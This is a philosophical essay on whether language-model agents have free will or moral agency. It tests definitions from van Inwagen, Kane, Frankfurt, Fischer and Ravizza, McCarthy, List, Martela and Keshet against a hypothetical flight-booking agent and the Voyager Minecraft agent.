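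Fleming objects that this notion of intelligence is far too broad, because any capacity a scientist could measure in a machine would count as more intelligence, and no experiment could then bear on consciousness. Fleming also points out that research on human consciousness has identified functions that go with it, including agency. If so, doing and feeling may be less separate than Seth, Block and Tononi suppose, at least in people, but this does not show that a thing must feel in order to act.

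Mitchell accepts that intelligence doesn't imply consciousness, but suggests that a chatbot's reasoning may be mere happenings and "not the act of a conscious entity". This conflates the distinction between doing something and having it happen inside you with the distinction between conscious and unconscious. People do things without attending to them, such as changing gear, and consciously undergo things they don't do, such as sneezing. Finding out whether the calculator multiplies, or the agent makes a booking, therefore requires an account of action, because learning that neither is conscious wouldn't answer the question.

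The case for requiring consciousness is stronger for moral agency, the capacity to be responsible for right and wrong. Kenneth Himma argued in "Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency" (2009) that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules. Himma thinks each of these abilities presupposes consciousness, so machines could be moral agents only if they could be conscious. Carissa Véliz reached a similar conclusion in "Moral Zombies" (2021), which compares algorithms to philosophers' zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Véliz holds that one must have felt pain to understand what inflicting it means, so a zombie would lack this understanding even if it listed pain among the things to avoid and gave it a high number. Véliz also holds that a thing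 that cannot feel cannot value anything, and concludes that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable.

Fenoglio describes an opposing camp that thinks a sufficiently complex functional organization would be enough for moral agency. List's view is similar. His "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) tentatively defends the view that some AI systems, like some companies, could qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions, and elsewhere he applies a similar functional approach to free will. A company can recognize a rule, notice that it has broken it, compensate the victims and change its procedures, all without feeling remorse. Véliz could reply that the company understands harm only through employees who have been hurt themselves, and that a language model has no employees. I don't see how to settle this without deciding what moral understanding consists of. If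 Himma and Véliz are right, an unfeeling agent that books the wrong flight is not to blame for the booking, even though it made it.

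## What "free will" could mean in this debate

If safety constraints on a language model have to wait until it has free will, someone must be able to tell when it does. Philosophers don't agree on what to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* describes free will as some capacity of rational agents to choose among courses of action, and says the question of which capacity "is what all the fuss is about".

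The debate is partly about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. In a 2009 survey, 59 per cent of the responding philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. About 14 per cent favoured libertarianism, which holds that determinism would rule out free will but that people have it anyway, and 12 per cent thought there is no free will. Peter van Inwagen reports these figures in *Thinking about Free Will* but distrusts them, because by then philosophers were using "free will" in different ways. Some meant the ability to act otherwise, and others meant whatever moral responsibility requires.

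A definition of free will must meet four requirements before anyone can use it to decide when constraints may begin. There must be a way to test whether a system satisfies it. Ordinary adults must satisfy it, because otherwise the same rule would exempt them from constraints. Present language models must fail it, or constraints could already begin. Satisfying it must also be relevant to how dangerous a system is, since there would otherwise be no reason to start constraints at that point. Whether a definition meets this last requirement depends on what constraints are for, but the other three can be checked against each definition as it stands.

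### The ability to do otherwise

People who say they had a choice usually mean that they could have done something else. Van Inwagen likewise defines free will as being able, at least sometimes, to act differently than one does. He argues that nobody has this ability if determinism is true.

Suppose Alice is in prison and is not going to escape, but is able to. She can then bring about a future in which she gets out. In a deterministic world, any such future would require at least one of three things: an uncaused break from the past, a past that was different all the way back to the Big Bang, or different laws of nature. Alice can't bring about a future that requires any of these, so she isn't able to escape after all.

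Philosophers call this the consequence argument. Van Inwagen gave a formal version in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He writes □p for "p is necessarily true" and Np for "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". Two rules govern N:

α: from □p, infer Np

β: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq

Let P₀ describe the whole world at some moment before people existed, let L state the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as that Alice stays in her cell today.

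1. □((P₀ & L) → P), which is what determinism implies
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)), from line 1 by logic
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)), from line 2 by rule α
4. NP₀, since nobody has a choice about the remote past
5. N(L → P), from lines 3 and 4 by rule β
6. NL, since nobody has a choice about the laws
7. NP, from lines 5 and 6 by rule β

Nobody has a choice about whether Alice stays in her cell, and the same reasoning works for everything that anyone does.

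Rule β has turned out to be the weak point. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson described a coin that nobody tosses. The coin doesn't land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, since nobody can make a tossed coin come up heads. The same goes for tails. The two rules then imply that nobody has a choice about the coin landing neither way, but anyone could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and strengthened the definition of N to avoid it.

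Many compatibilists instead dispute what "able" means. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Christian List explains their usual strategy with a choice of drinks. List had coffee that morning. On this view he could have had tea, because he would have had tea if his history had been slightly different and he had wanted it. List admits that this looks like watering free will down, since what he wants to say is that tea was open to him at that very moment. (His own theory puts the open alternatives at the level of agents instead of particles.)

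A direct test for van Inwagen's ability would be to return a system to exactly the same state, let it run again and see whether it ever does something else. Engineers can come close to doing this with software, and an ordinary language model fails the test because its output repeats exactly when everything is held fixed. Nobody can run the test on a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* emphasizes that determinism is an empirical claim about the laws of nature. Nobody knows whether that claim is true. Even proof that the laws are probabilistic wouldn't show that anyone's decisions could have gone differently, because the chance events might make no difference in the brain.

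Ordinary adults might do badly on the test. Van Inwagen came to think that people who see clearly decisive reasons for one option are unable to take the other. On his view, someone who answers a ringing telephone without considering whether to do so was unable to let it ring. People then choose freely, if at all, only when they deliberate and find no obvious answer. Van Inwagen keeps most ordinary judgements of responsibility by tracing responsibility to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to swerve in time, but he could have avoided driving drunk. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thought the result discredited the premises and called it a "lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism."

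### Why chance is not enough

An operator could make a model pass the rerun test by drawing each token with a quantum device instead of a pseudo-random generator. If quantum events are undetermined, the same context could then really lead to different replies. Robert Kane, in *Free Will*, gives good reasons for not calling this freedom, although he is a libertarian himself.

Kane borrows an example from J. L. Austin, in which a golfer misses a three-foot putt because of a nervous twitch. If nothing in the past determined the twitch, the golfer could have holed the putt, but he still didn't miss freely. Kane then imagines a world in which such accidents are common and God has fixed everybody's motives in advance. An assassin whom God has made intend to kill the prime minister might, because of a twitch, hit the minister's aide instead. People in this world can do otherwise, but only by mistake,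 because they cannot want otherwise.

For Kane, free will requires that people could have acted in more than one way voluntarily, intentionally and for reasons. It also requires what he calls ultimate responsibility. If my character is enough to explain my choice, I must be partly responsible for that character because of things I did earlier. Martin Luther is supposed to have said, when he broke with Rome, that he could do no other. Kane accepts that Luther may have been right and still acted of his own free will, provided that his character was formed by earlier struggles that could have gone either way. Kane calls the choices in such struggles "self-forming actions".

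Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She is torn between stopping, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane suggests that two networks of neurons represent these motives and that each produces noise that hinders the other, so it is undetermined which will reach the threshold for a choice. She is trying to do both, so whichever she does, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. Kane compares her with a husband who swings his arm at a glass table in a rage. Even if it was a matter of chance whether the glass would break, that would not excuse him for breaking it.

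A scientist could in principle test Kane's proposal by looking for chance events in the brain that get amplified when people are torn between motives. Kane says the indeterminism "may very well not be there", so nobody yet knows whether ordinary adults have this kind of free will. Language models very probably don't, because the random draw comes after the network has computed its scores and doesn't result from a conflict between two efforts. An agent that buys an expensive ticket because of an unlucky draw is much more like Austin's golfer than like the businesswoman.

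### Being the ultimate source of one's choices

Kane's theory leaves open where the businesswoman's conscience and ambition came from. Galen Strawson argues in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that pursuing that question shows that nobody can be responsible in the way many people suppose.

Strawson argues that when people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including what they value and prefer. To be truly responsible for the action, they must be truly responsible for being that way, at least in some respects. This means they must have consciously chosen, for reasons, to be that way. But choosing for reasons requires already having some values to choose by, and those values would also need to have been chosen in light of earlier ones, and so on without end. True responsibility would therefore require people to be the cause of themselves, which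 is impossible.

Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain "true" responsibility, the kind that would make it at least intelligible to say that someone justly deserved eternal torment. He grants that people feel they have it. Someone who goes out to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note and meets a charity collector on the shop steps will feel that what happens next is entirely up to her, even if she accepts his argument against it.

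Strawson also accepts that people can change themselves, but he argues that heredity and early experience determine how they try and how far they succeed. Some changes might come from chance instead, but people aren't responsible for chance events, and he thinks it absurd that such events could make them responsible for anything else. Kane would answer that the businesswoman makes one set of reasons prevail by choosing it. They disagree about whether her endorsing the outcome is enough to make her responsible for it when nothing about her settled which outcome it would be.

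In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Robert Hartman challenges the premise that responsibility requires self-creation. He argues that common sense is divided, since some of our ideas about moral luck support the premise and others contradict it. For example, most people blame a cruel man for his cruelty even though they know he didn't choose his childhood.

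People who say that a language model "only does what its training made it do" are applying a standard like Strawson's. The model didn't choose its training data or the raters who scored its answers, but humans don't choose their genes or first language either. Everyone fails this standard, so applying it doesn't require an experiment.

### Frankfurt's case against alternatives

Both sides once took for granted that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that this principle is false.

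Frankfurt first imagines that Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat so terrifies Jones that he forgets his decision and obeys, he isn't responsible for the act. Suppose instead that he would have given in to the threat, like any reasonable person, but acts only on his original reasons. Then he seems just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty.

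Frankfurt therefore changes the story. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to decide and, if Jones is going to decide on something else, will use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain to make him decide as Black wishes. Black can tell in advance because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions and never before the other. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but it would be odd to excuse him on that ground, since Black's presence had no influence on what he did. Frankfurt proposes replacing the old principle with one on which people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

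Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place. A similar arrangement is easy to build around software. Suppose a flight-booking agent compares fares and buys a ticket for 180 euros, and its payment system would have blocked any ticket above 200. The block made it impossible to buy a ticket above that limit, but it doesn't help explain why the agent bought the one it did.

Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed the main reply to Frankfurt. Cain (2014) says it is generally agreed to be the most pressing difficulty for examples in which Black relies on a sign such as the twitch. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, an earlier cause determines his decision, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still decide the other way after the sign has appeared, so he has an alternative. Neither case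 clearly shows a person who is responsible but has no alternatives.

Fischer defends Frankfurt in *Libertarianism and Avoidability*, where he maintains that the examples work even if Jones's actual decision comes about in the way libertarians want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a case by Derk Pereboom that is meant to show how. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He can decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurs to him, and it is undetermined whether one will. Even if one does, he may still cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat as soon as it detected such a reason. None occurs to him, so the device stays idle and he cheats. Joe could not have decided to be honest, but nothing determined his decision in advance. A critic might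 still reply that the moral reason could have occurred to him, and the dispute is then about whether so slight an alternative matters.

Van Inwagen suspects that Frankfurt has refuted the principle as stated, but thinks that people are responsible for the consequences of their acts. He proposes instead that someone is responsible for a state of affairs only if they could at some point have prevented it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no consensus has emerged.

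Frankfurt's argument would make free will easier to investigate if it worked. Nobody can observe whether another future was open, but the process that actually led to an action is easier to study, whether in a person or a program. The definitions that compatibilists have proposed since 1969 mostly concern that process.

### Acting on desires one endorses

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt proposed that people have free will when the desire that moves them to act is the one they want to be moved by. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she also wishes she didn't want one, she has a second-order desire, meaning a desire about another desire. If she wants a particular desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

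Frankfurt distinguishes three drug addicts. One hates his craving and struggles against it, but the craving wins. His will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants. Another has conflicting desires but no preference about which of them prevails. Frankfurt calls this addict a wanton and says, as quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*, that "he does not care about his will". The third is happy to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt thinks this willing addict is responsible for taking the drug but still lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on.

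Critics have asked why a desire should carry special authority just because it is about another desire. A second-order volition might itself come from advertising or fear, and it then seems to need approval from a third-order desire. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt later shifted his attention to whether people identify wholeheartedly with some of their higher-order attitudes. Another worry is how a divided person becomes free. *It's Easy Being Free* describes an agent who could bring her desires into line through therapy. Under the simple form of the definition, she would become just as free if she gave up and stopped minding the conflict.

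Most adults have second-order volitions and often act in line with them, so they meet this definition much of the time. Everyday behavior provides evidence of this, such as a gambler asking a casino to ban him. Frankfurt counts non-human animals and young children as wantons, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which also question whether an adult without such volitions would cease to be a person.

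Whether a language model could have a second-order volition depends on what counts as a desire. If a desire is a state that steers behaviour towards some result, a programmer could write a routine that tracks which goal is steering an agent, checks it against a list of permitted goals, and switches goals when it isn't on the list. The routine would supply a crude second-order volition. Frankfurt would presumably reject it as far too simple to count, but anyone who rejects it has to say what is missing. If the answer is that nothing in the program feels like wanting, then the program differs from the gambler in lacking sentience, and saying that it also lacks free will identifies no further difference.

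A model's statements about its own wishes are weak evidence of whether it has any. A chatbot can produce "I wish I were less eager to please" because people write such sentences. For stronger evidence, researchers would have to find a state inside the model that represents one of its own tendencies, and show that altering the state changes whether the model follows that tendency. Jack Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts suggest that such work is possible, though they didn't test whether models endorse their own tendencies.

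### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew a different lesson from the story of Black and Jones. In their example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and her instructor lets her. If she had tried to go any other way, he would have turned the car to the right himself. Sally can't make the car go anywhere else, but she does guide it to the right. They call this guidance control, and hold that responsibility requires it but doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

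On their account, people have guidance control when the process that produces their action responds to reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Jones is in a voting booth, and his deliberation leads him to vote Republican. He has guidance control because the same process, given stronger reasons for voting Democrat, would in some circumstances have led him to recognize those reasons and vote accordingly. Black would have prevented him from voting Democrat, but that doesn't matter because Black is not part of Jones's deliberation.

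Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognizing reasons than for acting on them. A person must recognize reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. But a single case of acting on a reason to do otherwise is enough to show that the process behind the person's actions allows it. Weak-willed people, who know what they ought to do but mostly don't do it, can therefore meet the standard for acting. The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own, usually while growing up, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame.

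Much of this is easy to test by varying the reasons, keeping everything else the same and looking at what changes. The booking agent should switch flights if the traveller mentions a wheelchair and the cheap airline has no step-free boarding. If it refused a ticket at 210 euros but accepted the same ticket at 250, its choices would follow no intelligible pattern. To test moral reasons, one could tell the agent that the credit card belongs to someone who hasn't agreed to pay. Since developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, their systems will respond to at least some moral reasons, though it takes experiments to find out how consistently.

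The ownership requirement is more promising for someone who wants to exclude software. Current models don't grow up among people who resent and forgive them. Training does lead a model to describe itself in certain ways, including as having made a mistake, but a self-description is not obviously the same as taking responsibility. This requirement is also the hardest part of the theory to test, because taking responsibility depends partly on how one sees oneself, and the evidence for this in a language model would again be mostly text.

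### McCarthy's free will for robots

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted a definition of free will that engineers could implement. McCarthy (2000) treats free will as a matter of degree, with none in a car, a little in a chess program and a lot in a human being. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) says a system has the simplest kind if it works out the consequences of several possible actions and then takes the action whose consequences it prefers.

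McCarthy writes Result(a, s) for the situation that the actor expects if it performs action a in situation s. With two possible actions, the theory consists of two formulas:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)), and otherwise a₂

The first specifies that the actor does what it chooses, and the second specifies how it chooses. McCarthy illustrates them with "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave John with two million dollars and the other with one million, so he takes the first action. The outcome is fully determined, but to reach it John has to consider both actions as possible. McCarthy thinks the human sense of having a choice comes from this.

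The paper from 2000 gives "can" a meaning that suits such a machine. In this sense, one part of a system can bring about whatever would happen if its outputs were disconnected and somebody sent other signals down the same lines. In one example, part 1 sends a number to part 2, which starts at 0 and adds whatever it receives. The rules make part 1 send a 2, so part 2 goes to 2 and can never come down again. If part 1 had sent a 1, part 2 would have gone to 1, so McCarthy says that part 1 can put part 2 in state 1 "but won't". Van Inwagen would object that this leaves out what the dispute is about, because the rules never allowed part 1 to send a 1. McCarthy's practical answer is that a program still working out what to do doesn't yet know what it will do, so it has to treat every output it could send as an option.

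Useful behavior isn't enough for free will in this sense, because an animal can behave usefully without comparing consequences. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly probably reacts directly to what it sees, and so does a person who blinks. McCarthy doubted that even apes compare consequences, and proposed an experiment to find out. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles, each set one of two ways, and ends up with either the ape or a rival. There are 64 possible combinations of settings. If the ape learns from 32 of them and then does well on the other 32 without more practice, it is probably working out the prize's path in its mind rather than relying on memory.

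Whether a system has free will in McCarthy's sense depends on how it works inside, so behaviour alone cannot settle the question. A program for noughts and crosses can look ahead at the consequences of each move, or it can look up the right move in a table. The two play identically, but only the first has free will in this sense. Inner workings are easier to examine in programs than in apes.

Ordinary adults pass this test, although they often act from habit and practise skills so that they don't need to deliberate. Chess programs pass too, as McCarthy says explicitly. Whether a language model passes depends on the case. Picking the highest-scoring next token is not yet a choice of this kind, because the scores don't predict what will happen if the model produces each token. But the booking agent may list three flights, note that one lands too late and another costs too much, and buy the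 third. It passes if the comparison led to the purchase, but not if it would have bought the same ticket whatever it had written.

McCarthy separates free will from praise and blame, which he thinks need further structure. Some will say that he is therefore no longer talking about free will. His definition is certainly much weaker than what van Inwagen or Kane have in mind. He was aware of this, and writes that readers who object on philosophical grounds to calling it real free will may call it an imitation.

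### Applying the requirements

The following table sets each definition against the requirements of testability, of including ordinary adults and of excluding present language models.

| Free will as | Can anyone test for it? | Do ordinary adults have it? | Do present language models lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do otherwise, with the same past and laws | Nearly, in software; not in people | Unknown | Yes, with pseudo-random sampling |
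| Self-forming actions (Kane) | In principle, but nobody has done it | Unknown | Very probably |
| Being the ultimate source (Strawson) | No experiment needed | No | Yes |
| Acting on endorsed desires | Partly | Mostly | Depends on what counts as a desire |
| Responding to reasons, with ownership | Yes for reasons, hardly for ownership | Yes | Probably, because of ownership |
| Choosing among represented options (McCarthy) | Yes, by examining the mechanism | Yes | Some agents may have it |

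The word-calculator argument needs a definition of free will that excludes every present machine and that people can be shown to meet. None of these definitions does both. If a definition is strict enough to exclude every present machine, it is impossible to show that people meet it, and Strawson's excludes people outright. A definition that people clearly meet, and that an investigator could check, requires abilities that engineers are already trying to build. The philosopher Frank Martela has argued that some agents based on language models already have free will in a functional sense.

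If a machine must be the ultimate source of its choices but a person need only respond to reasons, the difference between them comes from the choice of standard. Someone could also add consciousness to one of the modest definitions, which would exclude language models if they lack sentience. But that person would then have to defend a different claim, that constraints should apply only where there is consciousness.

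Fischer and Ravizza's account is the best option for a defender of the argument. Adults meet its conditions, and there is a serious case that present models do not, because nothing in their history amounts to taking responsibility. But that case rests on the condition that is hardest to check. Responsiveness to reasons also comes in degrees, so the defender would need to say how much is enough and justify that threshold by something other than a wish to exclude software.

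### If nobody has free will

Sceptics about free will apply the demanding standard to people as well as machines. Pereboom argued in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that human beings lack the control they would need to deserve blame, whether or not determinism is true. In his view, decisions fixed by earlier causes are not up to us in the required sense, and leaving them to chance gives us no more control. He allows that we might have had free will if we could cause decisions as agents, without prior events determining them, but thinks our best physical theories make this unlikely.

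Pereboom supports the first part with four versions of a murder. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate a man called Plum from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly and kills someone. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly and then left him alone. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way. In the last, he grew up normally in a deterministic world. In every version, Plum endorses his desire and responds to reasons, so he satisfies the usual compatibilist conditions. Most people wouldn't blame him in the first version, and Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any version and the next. Compatibilists can start from the last version instead and argue that an ordinary murderer is responsible, so Plum is too, even when scientists have designed his character.

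The programmed Plum clearly resembles a trained language model. Anyone who excuses the model because other people shaped its dispositions should explain why the same reason doesn't also excuse Plum, and then a person with an ordinary upbringing.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reached a similar conclusion from biology in *Determined* (2023). He traces an action back through neurons firing a second earlier, hormones over the preceding hours and days, adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes and culture. He finds no point at which the person could have stepped in free of these influences, and he challenges believers in free will to show him a neuron whose activity didn't depend on what came before. Compatibilists reply that they never claimed such neurons exist. By their definitions, a person shaped by these influences can still endorse their desires and respond to reasons. Sapolsky's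 evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that people are the ultimate source of their choices, but much less against the modest kinds of free will.

If sceptics about free will are right, neither language models nor people have it, so its absence cannot distinguish the two. A rule that delayed constraints until something had free will would delay them forever, for drivers and surgeons as well as for software. Sceptics who still want speed limits must justify them on other grounds.

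## Attempts to apply definitions of free will to language models

Since 2024, several philosophers and engineers have applied definitions of free will to language models. They disagree about whether the models qualify, although most start from modest definitions that ordinary adults meet.

### List's three conditions

Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from what courts need. A judge treats a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, but doesn't ask whether the criminal could break the laws of nature or had chosen his own character. What matters is whether he had ordinary powers of choice and control. List divides these powers into three conditions and holds that anything that meets all of them has free will:

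1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has several courses of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List's conditions for free will do not include consciousness, and he treats moral responsibility as a separate matter that also requires moral understanding. If an AI system met the conditions, the free will would belong to the system as a whole and not to the computer, just as we attribute free will to a person and not to the brain.

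List tests whether a system meets the conditions by extending Dennett's intentional stance and asking how well we can explain the system by assuming that it does. For Dennett, a system that people can explain well as an agent simply is one. List also offers a more realist version, in which a good explanation is only evidence that the system meets the conditions, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

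List has relaxed the wording. In the abstract of the first version, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. In the final version, from August 2025, List asks only whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to do so. More systems can pass the newer test, since a description may be useful even when another would also work.

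List argues that any intentional agent has alternative possibilities. A political scientist who explains why a woman voted for one party assumes that she could choose among several, considered them in light of her preferences, and picked one on that basis. The explanation makes no sense without the options. The same is true when an investigator asks why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping. If List is right, requiring alternative possibilities as a separate condition adds little, because anyone who accepts that a system is an intentional agent has already accepted that it has them.

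Causal control has a more definite test. An intention controls an action if the action would not have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with it in slightly different circumstances. Someone who raises an arm to vote yes would have kept it down without that intention, and would still have raised it if they had been sitting in another chair. The exact pattern of activity in their brain would have been different in the other chair, so List thinks the intention explains the action better than the pattern does.

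List argues that a program can have alternatives even if each of its steps follows from the one before, because what is possible for a system depends on how finely we describe its present state. Suppose a flight-booking agent has found two flights at 180 euros that both suit the traveller. Described by its goal and what it has found, the agent is in a single state. Described by the contents of the computer's memory, it could be in any of many states, which differ in the exact wording of the record so far or the setting of the random-number generator. Each detailed state leads to one purchase, but some lead to the morning flight and others to the evening flight. Both purchases are therefore possible given only the agent's goal and information, and List holds that free will needs only the alternatives at this level.

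An incompatibilist will object that the coarser description leaves out the facts that determine what the system does. A roulette wheel also has many possible results if we ignore the exact speed of the ball, but it doesn't choose among them. List can answer that treating the wheel as an agent doesn't explain it any better. But then the case for free will rests almost entirely on how well we can explain a system by treating it as an agent, and the point about levels of description only removes an objection to that case.

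List also has to keep his test from being too easy to pass. He doesn't attribute free will to a chess computer or a thermostat, because simpler descriptions of both are available. A chess computer compares the legal moves and plays the one with the highest value, which sounds like choosing, but we can also describe it as following a rule that turns each position into the next. We can describe a thermostat as a switch. List would attribute free will to a system so complex that nobody could in practice explain it without mentioning goals and choices.

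On this view, whether a system has free will seems to depend partly on who is explaining it. If researchers came to understand a language model well enough to explain it without mentioning its goals, the model would lose its free will without changing. The realist version avoids this problem by treating a successful explanation as evidence of something about the system, which could remain true after the explanation was no longer needed. But a realist has to say what that something is, and this again requires examining the system's internal workings.

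### Martela on Voyager and an imagined drone

List concludes that some AI systems have free will to the extent that they meet the conditions. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in 2025 that two agents based on language models do meet them. These are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela thinks the conclusion applies broadly to currently available language-model agents.

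According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, something has what Martela calls functional free will if an observer can't understand its behaviour without assuming that it makes free choices. This is close to List's original, stricter test. In the study's abstract, which appeared in Neuroscience News, Martela adds that functional free will doesn't require consciousness or intentions that alter physical chains of cause and effect.

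Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager in 2023, using the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft. They gave it the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible. Voyager's harness describes the character's possessions and surroundings to GPT-4 and prompts it to propose a task, such as making a stone pickaxe. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. The harness runs the program in the game, returns any error messages, and prompts GPT-4 to try again if the task has failed. It stores working programs in a library for later use.

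Much of the evidence for Voyager's intentional agency is observable. Its current task is written in plain text, the programs that follow serve that task, and it tries again after a failure. But we have to infer that the text works as Voyager's own desire. Wang and colleagues wrote both the general aim and the loop that keeps returning to the task, so a sceptic can attribute the persistence to them. On List's account this doesn't matter, because he asks whether the whole system pursues goals, not where it got them.

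The evidence for alternative possibilities is weaker. Wang and colleagues designed Voyager to propose tasks that suit its situation, such as collecting sand and cactus before iron if it starts in a desert. Doing different things in different places doesn't show that Voyager could have done something else in the same place, and a log records only the task it took up. Martela and List argue that we have to treat iron as an option to explain why Voyager collected sand instead. Random sampling contributes very little, since Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for everything except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1.

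The best evidence concerns causal control, because Wang and colleagues intervened in the system. When they replaced GPT-4's proposals with randomly chosen tasks, Voyager discovered 93 per cent fewer distinct items, so its choice of tasks makes a large difference to what it achieves. A closer match for List's test would be to change one task from "make a stone pickaxe" to "catch a fish", keep everything else the same, and see whether Voyager tries to do so. Even that would show only that the written task steers the system. Other experiments would be needed to find out whether anything inside GPT-4 works as an intention.

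We therefore have good reasons to explain Voyager as an agent that pursues goals. Martela's stronger claim, that we cannot understand its behaviour in any other way, is doubtful. Someone with the program and the logs can trace many of its steps from input text to output code, though this would be a poor way to predict what it will try next.

The Spitenik example adds less because Martela made up the machine's behaviour. The example is plausible, since he gives Spitenik the cognitive abilities of today's drones, but it can only show how the definition would classify such a machine.

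Martela concludes that moral responsibility may move from developers to AI agents, although an agent needs more than free will to be morally responsible. He also says that AI needs "a moral compass", especially as developers give it more freedom. If he is right about current agents, they already meet the word-calculator argument's condition for constraints.

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

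Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have any free will that matters for responsibility. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, directs the argument at transformers, the network design behind most language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
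3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both intrinsic intentionality and that capacity, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Transformer-based systems are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the premise about commitment by comparing a liar with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Unlike the seizure, the lie expresses a commitment to a course of action, for which the liar can answer. Negligence is harder to explain this way. A nurse who forgets a patient's medicine hasn't committed herself to leaving it out, yet she may well be to blame. Keshet could trace the blame to the duties the nurse accepted with her job. That would save the premise but make the link between commitment and action less direct than the example of the liar suggests.

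For the next premise, Keshet uses Searle's distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality to argue that a system whose states have meaning only to others cannot undertake anything. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty. Similarly, a person who makes a promise understands it as binding and can later recognize having broken it. Dennett would reject the distinction, and List's case for treating companies as responsible agents also counts against the premise.

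Keshet defines free will as the capacities to act for reasons and to own what one does. Free will in this sense doesn't require indeterminism, so the fact that computers are deterministic doesn't show that transformers lack it. Whether they lack it depends on whether they lack these two capacities.

Keshet argues that language models have several limits that bear on whether they have free will. Training rewards a model for matching statistical regularities in language, not for understanding or truth. A model that learns only from text connects tokens with other tokens, not with the things they stand for, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. Models that also process images or sound often still rely mainly on the text. A model also has no single point of view from which it could endorse or disown an output. Keshet says that reasoning models, which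 write out intermediate steps or compare several answers, have the same limits because they pick an answer by its likelihood, its consistency or an external score without recognizing any reason as a reason.

Keshet is right that sampling supplies neither of the missing capacities, for the reason Austin's missed putt illustrates. But the random draw is only the last step in producing a token. Suppose the booking agent has a 0.95 probability of buying the cheaper of two flights, and this falls to 0.02 when the traveller mentions needing step-free boarding. Any responsiveness to reasons lies in that change in probability, which happens before the draw.

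In an appendix replying to four objections, Keshet argues that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it but doesn't make those beliefs meaningful for the system. Keshet also argues that a model's moral arguments don't show moral agency, because the model may produce arguments for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two.

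Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief or an intention because of its causal role, whatever it consists of. Keshet replies that two systems may have the same inputs and outputs without both having meaningful states or owning their outputs. This reply works better against someone who looks only at behaviour than against a functionalist, who also considers how internal states cause one another. Systems with identical outputs can differ in how their internal states do this.

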